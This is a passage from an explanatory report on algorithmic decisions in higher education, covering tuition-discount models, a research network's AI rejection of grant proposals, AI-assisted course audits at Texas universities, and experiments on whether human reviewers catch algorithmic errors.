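The rate would rise even if the survey was often wrong. Suppose 10 of the 25 would have returned if left alone. The rate would then be 290/375, or 77%, which would still look like an improvement. Because of selective labels, the university would never learn about those 10 mistakes. At Georgia State, by contrast, a student whom the model wrongly flags can still graduate, which reveals the error.

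Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) reported that the survey's introduction presented it as a tool for students to learn about themselves, so they could not have protected themselves by answering carefully. An honest answer about loneliness or money problems would help an adviser at Georgia State, but on this survey it could have put a student on the list of people to remove.

Faculty members and the provost objected to the plan before it became public. Checking individual predictions would not have met their objection, since even a perfectly accurate list would have served the same purpose. Newman demoted the provost and fired two faculty members, one of them tenured, according to *The Questions Developed to Cull Students* (Jaschik, 2016). The student newspaper made the story public and also reported that Newman had compared struggling students to bunnies that had to be drowned. In a statement published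 by FIRE, the chairman of the university's board criticised the metaphor but defended the retention program and said it should continue. Newman resigned on February 29, 2016.

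## Distributing money: tuition discounts and research grants

Mount St. Mary's planned to use predictions about its students to improve its own figures. Many American colleges also use predictions in their own interest when they set scholarships, estimating how much each applicant's decision depends on the price. Research funders receive too many applications for too few grants, so in 2026 a British research network had AI reject half of the proposals before any person read them.

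### How a model sets a scholarship

A scholarship from a college's own budget is often just a discount on tuition, with no money paid to the student. Brookings' *Enrollment Algorithms Are Contributing To The Crises Of Higher Education* (2021), a paper by the policy analyst Alex Engler, describes software that first predicts how likely each prospective student is to enrol, then helps the college decide how to distribute scholarships so that more students enrol. According to New America's *The Automation of Admissions*, the predictions use data such as test scores, grades, postcode and whether the student has toured the campus.

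In a simplified version, the college chooses for each applicant the discount d that maximises

p(d) × (T − d)

where T is the full tuition and p(d) is the predicted chance that the applicant enrols if offered d. The product is the tuition the college can expect from that applicant. Suppose tuition is $30,000 and the college is considering discounts of $5,000 and $10,000 for two invented applicants, Ana and Ben.

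| Applicant | Discount | Chance of enrolling | Tuition after discount | Expected tuition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $5,000 | 0.20 | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Ana | $10,000 | 0.30 | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Ben | $5,000 | 0.40 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Ben | $10,000 | 0.45 | $20,000 | $9,000 |

Ana gets the larger discount and Ben the smaller one. Going from $5,000 to $10,000 cuts what the college collects from $25,000 to $20,000, so it pays off only if the chance of enrolling rises by more than a quarter. Ana's chance rises by half and Ben's by an eighth. If the college can choose any amount, the best discount is normally the one at which

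p′(d) / p(d) = 1 / (T − d)

At that point, one more dollar of discount raises the chance of enrolling by the same proportion as it lowers the tuition.

Family income affects the discount only if it helps to predict enrolment. Ana could have rich parents and several colleges competing for her, while Ben could be poor and live near only one college. Ben would then pay $5,000 a year more than Ana because he has no other college to choose.

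Need and price sensitivity often go together, however, so the formula can also favour poor applicants. Suppose a student can afford at most $8,000. With a $5,000 discount, she has a 2% chance of enrolling and the college can expect $500. With a $22,000 discount, her chance is 60% and the college can expect $4,800. A college with empty places would therefore offer her the larger discount. A nearly full college must also subtract V, the value of the place if someone else took it, so it maximises p(d) × (T − d − V). If V is $10,000, enrolling her at $8,000 leaves the college $2,000 worse off than giving the place to someone else.

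The hardest part is estimating p(d), because a college sees each applicant respond to only one offer. Data from past offers can also be misleading. If a college gave its largest discounts to students with excellent grades, many of them probably turned it down for good offers elsewhere, and a model based on those data might underestimate the effect of discounts. Varying the discounts at random would give better estimates, but similar families would then pay different prices. Small errors in p(d) can change which discount the college should offer. If Ana's chance of enrolling with the larger discount were 24% instead of 30%, the college could expect only $4,800 from her and should have offered the smaller one.

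### What is known about use and effects

Engler (2021) reported in a summary of the paper for Tech Policy Press that more than 75% of colleges used data analytics for enrolment and that hundreds used algorithms to increase enrolment, especially through scholarships. The 75% includes colleges that use analytics only for planning, such as estimating how many dormitory beds or courses they will need.

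More recent figures look much lower. In the College Board's survey, for example, 13% of colleges used AI for statistical analysis of enrolment. This probably doesn't mean that colleges have given up the practice, because "data analytics" is a broader term than "AI", and an admissions leader may not think of a vendor's statistical model as AI.

The clearest evidence of an effect comes from a single unnamed university. Government Technology describes a 2019 University of Washington study in which using algorithms to distribute aid helped raise the yield (the share of admitted students who enrol) by over 23% among out-of-state students. A higher yield does not always mean more revenue. In Ben's case, the larger discount would raise the yield by an eighth but reduce expected tuition by a tenth. The yield also doesn't show whether students could afford to stay until they graduated.

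Engler is mainly concerned with what happens to students after they enrol, and argues that these algorithms may be worsening low graduation rates, student debt and racial inequality. This is plausible because a discount just large enough to persuade a student to enrol may be too small to keep them there for four years. But a college could measure this harm only by comparing its students with similar ones who received aid according to need, which is much harder than measuring a gain in yield.

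The colleges' best defence is that they need the money. The Regulatory Review notes, in its account of Engler's paper, that colleges without large endowments are under enormous pressure to enrol enough students. A college that closes can't help poor students, and what it earns from a student who pays more may fund another student's discount. This argument works better for one college than for all colleges. Representatives of three vendors independently told Engler that their goal was to "build a better mousetrap", but a college that gains students often draws them from other colleges. If rival colleges all buy similar software, each may enrol much the same students as before and collect less tuition.

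Vendors and consultants have a different defence, which New America's *The Story the Enrollment Management Industry Likes to Tell* (2021) criticises. They say their tools are neutral, and that a college can use them to make its student body more or less diverse. The mathematics does allow either aim. A college could add a rule that no family below a certain income pays more than $20,000 and use the model to calculate the cost, which for Ben would be $1,000 in expected tuition. But if the tool is neutral, the college is responsible for the aim it chose and can't blame the software for Ben's offer.

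### Who could notice a wrong offer

Applicants see only their own offers. If Ben hears that Ana was offered twice as much, he cannot tell whether the difference is a mistake unless he knows her grades, her family's income and what the college wanted from its new class. Even then, he could not see the predicted probabilities that produced the two offers.

The college sees every offer, but its mistakes look like ordinary results. An applicant who goes elsewhere because the offer was too low looks like someone who was never very interested. If a family borrows heavily to pay too high a price, the college's records show a successful enrolment. An aid officer who reviews offers one at a time can correct a wrong income figure, but nothing in the file gives the correct discount. Families can ask for more aid, but this mainly helps those who know they can.

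An auditor with access to all the offers could find more. They could compare what rich and poor applicants with similar records had to pay, or change only the postcode in a file and rerun the model, much as an investigator could have changed a surname at St George's. A college has little financial reason to commission such an audit, because overcharging a student who enrols anyway increases its revenue.

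### The research network that let AI reject proposals

Grant applicants can more easily discover how a funder treats them, because they enter the same competition and often know one another. This was true of applicants to CRANE, the Cyber security Research and Networking Environment, because only its members could apply. CRANE is an academic network led by the Oxford professor Andrew Martin. According to the University of Oxford's *New UKRI-funded network to bolster UK's cyber security research ecosystem*, it has £6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder.

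In June 2026 CRANE invited proposals for research projects of up to nine months. It had about £580,000 to distribute, enough for at least 11 grants of up to £50,000 each. Proposals were due on July 31, and CRANE expected to announce the results by September 11. Two weeks after that date, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half of the proposals before they reached a human reader.

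CRANE had told applicants that it might use AI, but not that AI alone might reject them. In its call document, CRANE (2026) said that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals", and slides from a CRANE (2026) webinar included a similar sentence. The call's web page, *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, did not mention AI in the assessment.

Those who did open it had good reason to expect a human reader. The document promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that an award panel would decide the final ranking and identify proposals that were not good enough to fund. For half of the proposals, the AI made that last judgment first, and there was no reviewer to hold accountable for the result. Whether the law permits such a decision without human involvement is a separate question. One of the research topics in the call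 was how to avoid automation bias and keep meaningful human control.

The call document does not name the AI tool, explain how it would judge proposals or mention any test of its accuracy. It sets no cut-off score and does not provide for anyone to read a sample of the rejected proposals. Without such a check, CRANE could not know how many good proposals it was rejecting. It is also unclear whether half of the proposals fell below a fixed standard or CRANE wanted to halve the work. In the second case, whether a proposal was rejected depended on who else had applied.

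A human check would not have taken long. Proposals could be up to 4,000 words long, which takes about 17 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. One person could read 50 rejected proposals of that length in about 14 hours, and five people could do it in an afternoon. A proper review takes longer, but one reading would be enough to notice that the AI had misunderstood a proposal.

### How CRANE and UKRI responded

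Jones (2026) reported in *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* that by October 5, CRANE had promised to repeat the whole review process after a backlash from academics. The proposals were competing for the same money, so a fair comparison meant reviewing all of them, although reassessing only the rejected half would have been quicker. UNAM similarly had to retest applicants it had already admitted. Researchers whose proposals the AI had passed now had more competition.

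The repeat also upset the timetable. CRANE wanted projects to end by June 2027, so a nine-month project would have had to start at the beginning of October. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and showed no awards from it. CRANE withdrew the AI's rejections as final decisions, but it is not publicly known whether any of the rejected proposals have won a grant.

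Academics criticised UKRI as well as CRANE, although CRANE ran the competition. UKRI's own policy on grant assessment, announced earlier in September, gives little support to what CRANE did. UKRI committed to "maintaining the centrality of human judgment to funding decisions". According to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*, it planned to begin with a retrospective trial comparing AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people had made, so a wrong rejection by the AI would harm nobody.

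The Innovation and Research Caucus had also advised UKRI, in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), to use AI for administrative stages such as pre-screening and classifying applications, but not for peer review or final funding decisions. Press reports describe CRANE's use of AI as "triage", which obscures this distinction. Rejecting a proposal for exceeding the word limit is administrative work, but software that rejects one for a weak research question is doing peer review, even if it happens at the start. Administrative faults are unlikely to explain why half of the proposals failed, so CRANE's tool was probably judging quality.

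CRANE states on its website that its lead and co-leads are accountable for the network, and an EPSRC manager sits on its independent steering group. The case suggests that a funder's policy on AI also needs to cover the networks that distribute its money, because applicants will hold the funder responsible anyway.

### Why funders want AI to screen proposals

Applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% over seven years while the number of grants it funds halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. These figures imply the success rate fell by more than 70% (0.5/1.8 ≈ 0.28 of its earlier level). AI has made proposals easier to write, but tighter budgets also contributed to the fall, as Salmon (2026) points out in *The challenges of grant assessment reform*. UKRI wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031.

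The alternatives to AI also have drawbacks. UKRI plans to limit how many applications each university can submit to some competitions. According to an earlier review of peer review that Salmon cites, this moves the work of selecting proposals to universities, some of which have less experience of it. UKRI will also test having its own staff reject weak applications before peer review. Hurried staff might make as many mistakes as an AI, but applicants would at least know that a person had made the decision and could be asked to explain it.

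### How well reviewers agree with AI and with each other

Direct evidence on how well AI judges grant proposals is scarce. The Open University's Knowledge Media Institute (KMi) has access to funded and unfunded UKRI applications and is testing several roles for AI, including triage, a third reviewer and a "meta-reviewer" that combines other people's opinions. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* gave October 2026 as the target for a blueprint that funders could adopt. Doctoral admissions is a related task. At Texas, reviewers agreed with GRADE less often than with each other, but GRADE was much simpler than current language models.

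Human reviewers often disagree about proposals. In September 2026 the appeals committee of the Croatian Science Foundation examined complaints about grants worth €60,000 to €200,000. The foundation asks reviewers to reconcile widely different scores, but srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte* reports that many kept their original scores and that the averages sometimes still differed by six points or more. The committee wanted the foundation to ask for another review in such cases. These decisions were disputed, so they probably show more disagreement than usual. The committee also had well-founded suspicions that some reviewers had used AI to write their reviews, so sending a proposal to a person does not guarantee a human judgement.

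Disagreement between reviewers makes an early cut risky. Suppose a panel and an AI independently score 100 proposals competing for 12 grants. If the two sets of scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.4, cutting the AI's bottom half would remove about three of the panel's 12 winners. Even with a correlation of 0.6, it would remove one or two. A second human panel would remove just as many if it agreed with the first only as well as the AI did.

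Requiring two independent judgements before rejecting a proposal would lose fewer good proposals, though it would also save the funder less time. Suppose a person also reads the 50 proposals in the AI's bottom half, without seeing its comments, and the funder rejects only those that the person would also put in the bottom half of the field. If the judgements of the AI, the reader and the panel all correlate with each other at 0.4, this would remove about 32 proposals instead of 50, but only about one of the 12 winners.

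A wrong rejection can affect a researcher for years. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe a Dutch study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt of early-career researchers whose proposals received almost identical scores. Over the next eight years, those who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly lost, partly because the losers were less likely to apply again. The study did not find that the winners' later success came from doing better research with the first grant.

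That finding also complicates the training and testing of AI reviewers. A developer might use later funding as a sign that a proposal was good, but the researcher may have received it because they won the first grant. Past panel decisions are no better as a standard, for the same reasons as past admissions decisions. UKRI's retrospective trial can therefore measure how often AI agrees with the panels, but not which was right when they disagree.

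Estonia's research council also plans to test AI on grant applications. Mari Moora, the vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, objected in November 2026 that the council had not explained what task the AI would perform or how it would judge the results. In ERR News' *Prorector*, Moora notes that human reviewers declare conflicts of interest and risk their reputations, whereas it is hard to find out what an AI's score is based on. That would make decisions influenced by the score harder to challenge. Moora also fears that researchers will write for the algorithm instead of presenting their ideas in the way that best supports serious evaluation.

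CRANE's second review could provide some of the missing evidence. If its reviewers don't know which proposals the AI rejected, CRANE could count how many of the eventual winners came from the rejected half. CRANE would also need a second group of reviewers to score a sample independently, because some disagreement would be normal even between two human reviewers.

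## Auditing courses with AI at Texas public universities

Public universities in Texas have used AI to search what their professors teach. In September 2025, the Texas A&M University System began auditing courses at all 12 of its universities with a tool that ran on OpenAI's services. In an early test, an official got a different number of courses on feminism each time she reworded her question. By the end of January 2026, the system's main university had cancelled six courses and announced that it would close a degree program. People made those decisions, and it is hard to establish how much the tool contributed.

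### Why Texas A&M audited its courses

A student at the main campus in College Station secretly recorded a dispute with her lecturer, Melissa McCoul, over a lesson on gender identity in a children's literature class. A state legislator posted the video on September 8, 2025. The next day the system's chancellor, Glenn Hegar, announced an audit of all courses but did not explain its criteria, according to The Texas Tribune (2025), a nonprofit news organisation. The university fired McCoul, and its president resigned later that month. FIRE's *Texas Censors Faculty Instruction* records that five other Texas university systems also began course reviews that autumn.

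Officials said that McCoul's lesson did not match the course's catalogue description, and that an audit would ensure students knew what they were signing up for. An accurate description does matter to a student who has to take the course. McCoul and other faculty replied that descriptions had always been broad and that professors were expected to design their own syllabi.

On November 13 the regents, who govern the system, added a second purpose. Campus presidents would have to approve any course that advocated "race or gender ideology" or topics related to sexual orientation or gender identity. Professors could no longer teach material inconsistent with their approved syllabus. James Hallmark, the vice chancellor in charge of the audit, told the regents that universities would enter syllabi and course details into a database, and AI would look for content inconsistent with the approved syllabi.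 The data would also show whether students could avoid a particular course. PBS reported that Hallmark described the goal as curricular review, "not policing individual speech".

Ten professors testified, eight of them against the policies. Andrew Klein, a geographer, said the wording was so vague that colleagues assumed it banned all teaching on the topics. Miranda Sachs, a historian, feared that she could no longer teach about the Holocaust. One regent, John Bellinger, answered that "there's got to be some common sense in this", according to The Texas Tribune. That kind of judgment is hard to express in a search query, and the regents left each president to decide where teaching ended and advocacy began.

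### Why the counts changed

Korry Castillo, the system's chief strategy officer, tested the tool on September 25 by asking how many courses at one regional university discussed feminism. In emails obtained by The Texas Tribune, Castillo told colleagues that either the tool was learning from her earlier queries or they needed to refine their requests. Mark Schultz, the deputy chief information officer, warned of "an inherent risk of inaccuracy" that staff training could reduce but probably not eliminate.

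A changed count does not prove that the tool made a mistake. A history course with one lecture on the women's movement discusses feminism but is not about feminism, so asking which courses discuss feminism and asking which are about it can produce different counts that are both correct. Language models also usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Earlier questions in a conversation can also influence later answers, which may be what Castillo suspected.

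Staff could have separated these causes by asking the same question ten times in new conversations, then trying ten wordings that a person judged equivalent. They would have needed to compare the lists of courses as well as the totals, since two searches can each return 40 courses but share only 20. Chris Bryan, the system's spokesman, said staff were testing the tool's accuracy and repeatability, including its response to misleading prompts, and that people reviewed the results. He did not say whether staff had resolved the problem.

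The system planned for about 20 employees to run hundreds of queries each semester. Unless they all used the same saved queries, whether a course was flagged could depend on which employee wrote the query. Castillo also told colleagues that she would share search terms in person or by phone instead of by email. There may have been an ordinary reason for this, but such conversations leave no record that a professor could later use to learn why a search had flagged a course. The system did not give the Tribune its list of search terms.

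Martin Peterson, a philosopher at College Station who studies the ethics of technology, said nobody had asked the university's AI council for advice. The council has a committee that helps set standards for responsible use of AI. Peterson opposed the audit in general but thought the system could perhaps use such a tool if it did its "homework" first.

### What a hand-labelled sample would have shown

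The missing homework was a reference standard, a set of courses that people had already read and labelled, against which to check the tool's answers. Suppose two people read 100 syllabi and agree that 20 of the courses discuss feminism. Staff then put the question to the tool in three ways:

| Wording | Courses returned | Correct | Wrongly returned | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
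| A | 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 60% | 75% |
| B | 12 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 83% | 50% |
| C | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 60% | 60% |

Precision is the share of the returned courses that belong on the list, and recall is the share of the courses belonging on the list that the tool returned:

Precision = correct / (correct + wrongly returned)

Recall = correct / (correct + missed)

Wording C gives the right total, 20, but eight of the courses it lists do not belong there and eight that do are missing. An official who knew only the totals would choose C, even though its list is the worst. The choice between A and B depends on how the list will be used. If a professor has to rewrite every course on it, low precision creates pointless work and pressure. If it is only a starting point for careful readers, low recall matters more, because those readers will not see the omitted courses.

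A sample of 100 is large enough to compare wordings on a common topic, but too small to estimate recall well when the topic is rare. Suppose the tool returns 400 of 5,400 syllabi. Readers check 50 of these and find that 30 belong, which suggests about 240 correct results. They also check 50 of the 5,000 syllabi it did not return and find one that belongs, which suggests about 100 missed courses and a recall of 71%. But finding one in 50 is consistent with anywhere from about three to more than 500 missed courses, so recall could be between 31% and 99%. If they checked 1,000 of the unreturned syllabi and found 20 that belong, the range would narrow to roughly 61% to 80%. At five minutes each, checking 1,000 would take about 83 hours, compared with 450 hours to read all 5,400.

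Labelling courses by hand would also have tested whether readers could apply the policy consistently. If two readers agree on only 80 of 100 courses, any tool must disagree with at least one of them on each of the other 20, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 90%. Texas A&M's readers would have struggled to agree because the definitions kept changing, and the same syllabus could need a different label under each version. In December 2025, the system's guidance defined advocacy as ridiculing beliefs or requiring students to hold certain ones. The College Station provost's version also included arguing for a cause. By mid-January, new guidance banned teaching the topics in core courses, whether or not the professor advocated anything.

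The experts the Tribune quoted in December 2025 had a more basic objection. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said that such systems only predict likely next words and do not understand what they process. Chris Gilliard of the Critical Internet Studies Institute added that users can push the systems towards the answer they want. Language models have improved greatly since then, and whether they understand text is a poor guide to how well they search it. The error rate on labelled courses measures this directly. Even a very capable model needs this test, because nobody can tell from a plausible list which courses are missing.

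T. Philip Nichols, who studies educational technology at Baylor University, objects that a syllabus may not show how a professor treats a topic in class. This objection depends less on the state of the technology, because even a perfect reader of syllabi could not tell from a line such as "Week 5: gender and the family" whether the professor will advocate anything.

### AI as an editor at Texas State

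At Texas State University, which belongs to a different system, the documented use of AI came after administrators had flagged courses for review. In October 2025 they flagged 280 courses and told professors to remove non-neutral wording from titles, descriptions and learning outcomes. The courses included Social Inequality, Freedom in America and Chinese-English Translation. The university declined to tell the Tribune how it had chosen the courses, so it is unclear whether AI helped choose them.

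Administrators gave professors a prompt to paste into an AI writing assistant. The prompt instructed the assistant to identify language that signalled advocacy or ideological commitment and to write three alternatives without it. Administrators also discouraged words such as "challenging" and "decolonizing", and proposed changing the title "Combating Racism in Healthcare" to "Race and Public Health in America".

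Some of this is defensible. A learning outcome that requires students to "embrace activism" grades them on their commitments, and professors could reject the assistant's suggestions. But professors had to finish by December 10 or risk having the course dropped from the spring schedule. Aimee Villarreal, an anthropologist who leads the campus chapter of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), said this pressure may have led some to use the assistant. Faculty normally run such revisions themselves and take longer.

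Neutral wording can also make a description less accurate. A course about how hospitals reduce racism fits the old title better than the new one. If the professor changes only the title, students learn less from it about the course, which works against Texas A&M's stated aim for its audit.

### How much of the outcome rested on AI

Hallmark told regents on January 14, 2026, that the system had used AI to screen courses under the new policy, according to WTAW's *Update From The Texas A&M System And The A&M President*. Later that month, the College Station campus announced that it had reviewed about 5,400 syllabi and cancelled six courses, or 0.11%. Deans had sent 54 courses to the president and provost, and the president had granted 48 exceptions. Texas A&M University said in the announcement, which does not mention AI, that faculty members and department heads did most of the review work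 and changed hundreds of syllabi.

The six cancellations understate the policy's effect because they exclude courses that faculty had revised earlier, as the university confirmed to The Texas Tribune (2026). A dean had told staff that the policy might affect roughly 200 courses in Arts and Sciences alone. Peterson revised a course by replacing units on race and gender, including readings from Plato's *Symposium*, and later left for another university. The interim president responded that other courses that spring still included Plato.

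AAUP's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which gives the professors' side of a lawsuit, describes how one course was cancelled. Leonard Bright had taught a graduate course on ethics in public policy for seven years. His department head said that some readings for week 5 required an exception. The vice provost accepted the readings on the condition that Bright disavow advocacy, but objected to the words "sexual orientation" in a general statement about the course. The dean then asked for every occasion on which the topic would come up. Bright said that he could not predict this in a discussion course, and the dean cancelled the course after its first meeting. The complaint describes only people making these judgements, although a word search could easily have found the phrase "sexual orientation". The officials gave different reasons for flagging the same syllabus,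 so the inconsistency did not come only from software.

AI's role is easier to identify at Tarleton State University, another member of the system. According to the complaint, a department head told historians in December 2025 to upload their syllabi to Simple Syllabus, an AI-powered platform, and warned that words such as "diverse", "bias", "gender", "climate" and "ethnicity" would receive extra scrutiny. Searching for these words would produce false positives, such as statistics courses that cover biased estimates and geography courses that cover climate. Administrators later ordered one historian, Aaron George, to remove *The Gay Manifesto* and Kevin Kruse's *White Flight*, but left an essay by the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly against equal rights for women. Neither removed title contains any of the five quoted words, so the full list may have been longer, or a person may have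 selected the readings. A separate order to George followed a complaint sent to the president, not a search.

The largest claim for AI came from the Texas Tech University System. Its chancellor, Brandon Creighton, said in April 2026 that it had "built an AI algorithm" to review syllabi, readings and lesson plans from about 14,000 courses. KSAT's *Texas Tech System leader cancels academic programs “centered on” sexual orientation* (2026) gives the system's figures:

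| Stage | Courses |
|---|---|
| In the review | about 14,000 |
| Initially identified | 1,403 |
| Changed before reaching the regents' committee | 299 |
| Reviewed by the committee | 92 |
| Recommended for change | fewer than 60 |

At most about a quarter of the identified courses (359 of 1,403) led to a reported change. These figures don't indicate recall, and the share changed doesn't measure precision, because professors may have changed acceptable courses out of caution. It is also unclear how many of the 1,403 courses the algorithm found, since faculty had to submit content for review themselves as well.

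In a May survey, faculty members reported changes or requests for changes in 277 courses at the main campus alone, according to KSAT's *Teaching restrictions prompted half of surveyed Texas Tech faculty to alter courses* (2026). About half of the 367 respondents had altered content on their own initiative. Only 17% of the faculty responded, and those most affected had the most reason to, so the survey is a poor basis for estimating a total. But it does show that a count of formal decisions misses some changes.

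The AAUP's separate lawsuit against Texas Tech alleges that AI summaries of readings sometimes referred to concepts that do not exist, according to Defector's *Here’s What Texas Tech’s Leadership Is Being Sued For Censoring*. An administrator who has not read the book can't easily notice such an error. The professor who assigned the book could catch it, but only if the university shows them the summary and lets them dispute it.

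### Exceptions, appeals and lawsuits

At College Station, a professor who wanted to keep restricted material in a course outside the core could ask for an exception from the president, who also enforced the policy. Landon Sadler, a lecturer in English, had support from his dean and department head for a course on LGBTQ literature. According to the AAUP's complaint, the president rejected the justification as not compelling enough, and the university did not let Sadler resubmit it. McCoul, however, could formally appeal her dismissal. Faculty panels sided with her, but the university did not reinstate her, and she sued in February 2026.

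The AAUP sued Texas Tech in July. In August, the AAUP and four professors, including Bright, Sadler and George, sued the Texas A&M regents in federal court in Houston. Priest (2026) reported in *Texas A&M sued over teaching limits on race, gender* that they asked the judge to declare the policy unconstitutional and restore cancelled courses. They argue that the policy is too vague to follow and suppresses one side of an argument, violating their rights to free speech and due process. The system told Higher Ed Dive that the suit is "without merit". Hegar had earlier said the policy balances academic freedom with academic responsibility. The case was still pending in September, according to Duke Law's *Texas A&M System*.

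The Texas A&M suit is mainly about the rule, with the software only a small part of it. A more thorough search would not answer the professors' objection, because it would apply the disputed rule to more courses. If a court approved the rule, that would not show that the search was accurate. In *Crackdowns in the Classroom*, the faculty union Texas AFT objects that AI is replacing professors' expertise. At College Station, professors and department heads still did most of the reviewing, but they used criteria that the regents and administrators had set.

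### Program closures and enrolment forecasts

The Texas cases provide little evidence that universities used AI in closing programs. When College Station ended its women's and gender studies degrees in January 2026, 25 students were majoring in the subject and 31 were minoring in it. Administrators cited low enrolment and cost in an email to faculty, while the public announcement also cited the new policy. Neither explanation mentions an AI model, and low enrolment can be established without one. Hallmark's database includes enrolment numbers, but the stated purpose of the detailed course data was to find out whether students had a choice of courses, not to predict demand.

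There is also little evidence on forecasting. In its survey, the College Board asked about AI for statistical analysis of enrolment, which could include both predicting how many applicants will accept an offer and deciding which programs to keep.

An enrolment forecast is easier to test than a search for advocacy in courses, because the university can compare the forecast with the number of students who enrol. If the university closes the program, it can't make that comparison, because nobody learns how many students would have enrolled.

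Policy changes can also distort enrolment data. In September 2026 the Texas A&M regents removed 350 course entries from the core curricula that students must choose from, including the introduction to women's and gender studies at College Station. State law required this separate review, and the universities may still offer the courses. But the AAUP alleges that attendance often dropped sharply when courses lost their core status in the past. A model trained on enrolment after such a change could predict low demand for the subject, even though students had left because the course no longer counted towards a requirement.

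## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

The admissions experiment with 19,545 applications could not test whether people catch a tool's mistakes. Researchers have studied this in other settings, using tasks with known answers or decisions whose results they could observe later. Reviewers made a tool's output worse in some studies and corrected serious mistakes in others.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

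Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green's argument against them has six steps:

1. The policies let an agency use a risky tool as long as a person oversees it.
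2. Oversight reduces the risk only if that person can usually tell when the tool is wrong, and overrides it mainly in those cases.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. Oversight therefore does not make a flawed tool safe.
5. It does make the tool look safe, and it moves the blame for mistakes from the leaders and vendors responsible for the tool to the worker who signs the decision.
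6. Agencies therefore adopt flawed tools that they ought to have improved or rejected.

Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Police in London judged computer-generated face matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, but frequently to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. Explanations of a tool's output can also increase trust in its wrong recommendations. Agencies often adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

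Green illustrates the fifth step with a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The third step generalises from many different tasks, and Green acknowledges at least one exception, in child welfare. But the fifth step does not depend entirely on the third. If reviewers caught every mistake, people would find it harder to object to a tool that is unjust even when it is accurate. Green would keep people involved in decisions, but proposes that before an agency adopts a tool, it must show by experiment that its staff can oversee it, and the public or an elected body must then approve the plan.

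### A monitor who raised uptake but lowered accuracy

Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* (2024) tested this kind of oversight on a task similar to admissions. The researchers asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict American high school students' results on a mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject, and chose whether to receive recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told participants that both were equally accurate on average, and selected recommendations that never differed by more than two percentiles.

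For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became their answer, while the other 184 could adjust it. Being able to adjust it raised the share of choices in favour of the model from 66% to about 73% and made participants more confident in their answers. But the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles, a small increase that is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.04).

The monitors changed 63% of the recommendations, but they had difficulty choosing which ones to change. They adjusted 64% of the recommendations with smaller errors but only 60% of those that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, and they made smaller adjustments to the worst ones.

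This fits Green's argument, because a human monitor made the tool more attractive without making it more accurate. The design also made the monitors' task nearly impossible. They had the same nine facts as the model, and a model often makes its largest errors on people who do not fit their profile. If a student with a weak profile scored in the 95th percentile, nothing on the screen would have shown it. The monitors were also not experts, and they never learned how accurate their answers were.

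### Child-welfare workers who corrected bad scores

The exception Green acknowledges comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. A software fault then returned zero for some of the inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have produced.

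Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. They were less successful at catching scores that were too high, except at the top of the range. The tool labelled the riskiest cases "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. They investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake.

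Workers could have corrected a wrong score without noticing the error, by relying on information from the call and the family's records, which still contained the right data. They also took the tool into account. Among the cases that deserved the "mandatory" label according to the model, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers had time to inspect the records and had learned to do the job without a score. New staff who have always had a score may lack that experience.

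In a second study of the same county, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and others reported in 2022 that workers had reduced the tool's racial disparities. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
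|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The workers prevented the tool from widening the gap, but the gap was hardly smaller than before the tool existed. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers who used it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is better. They also point out that workers were not trying to predict the same outcome as the tool.

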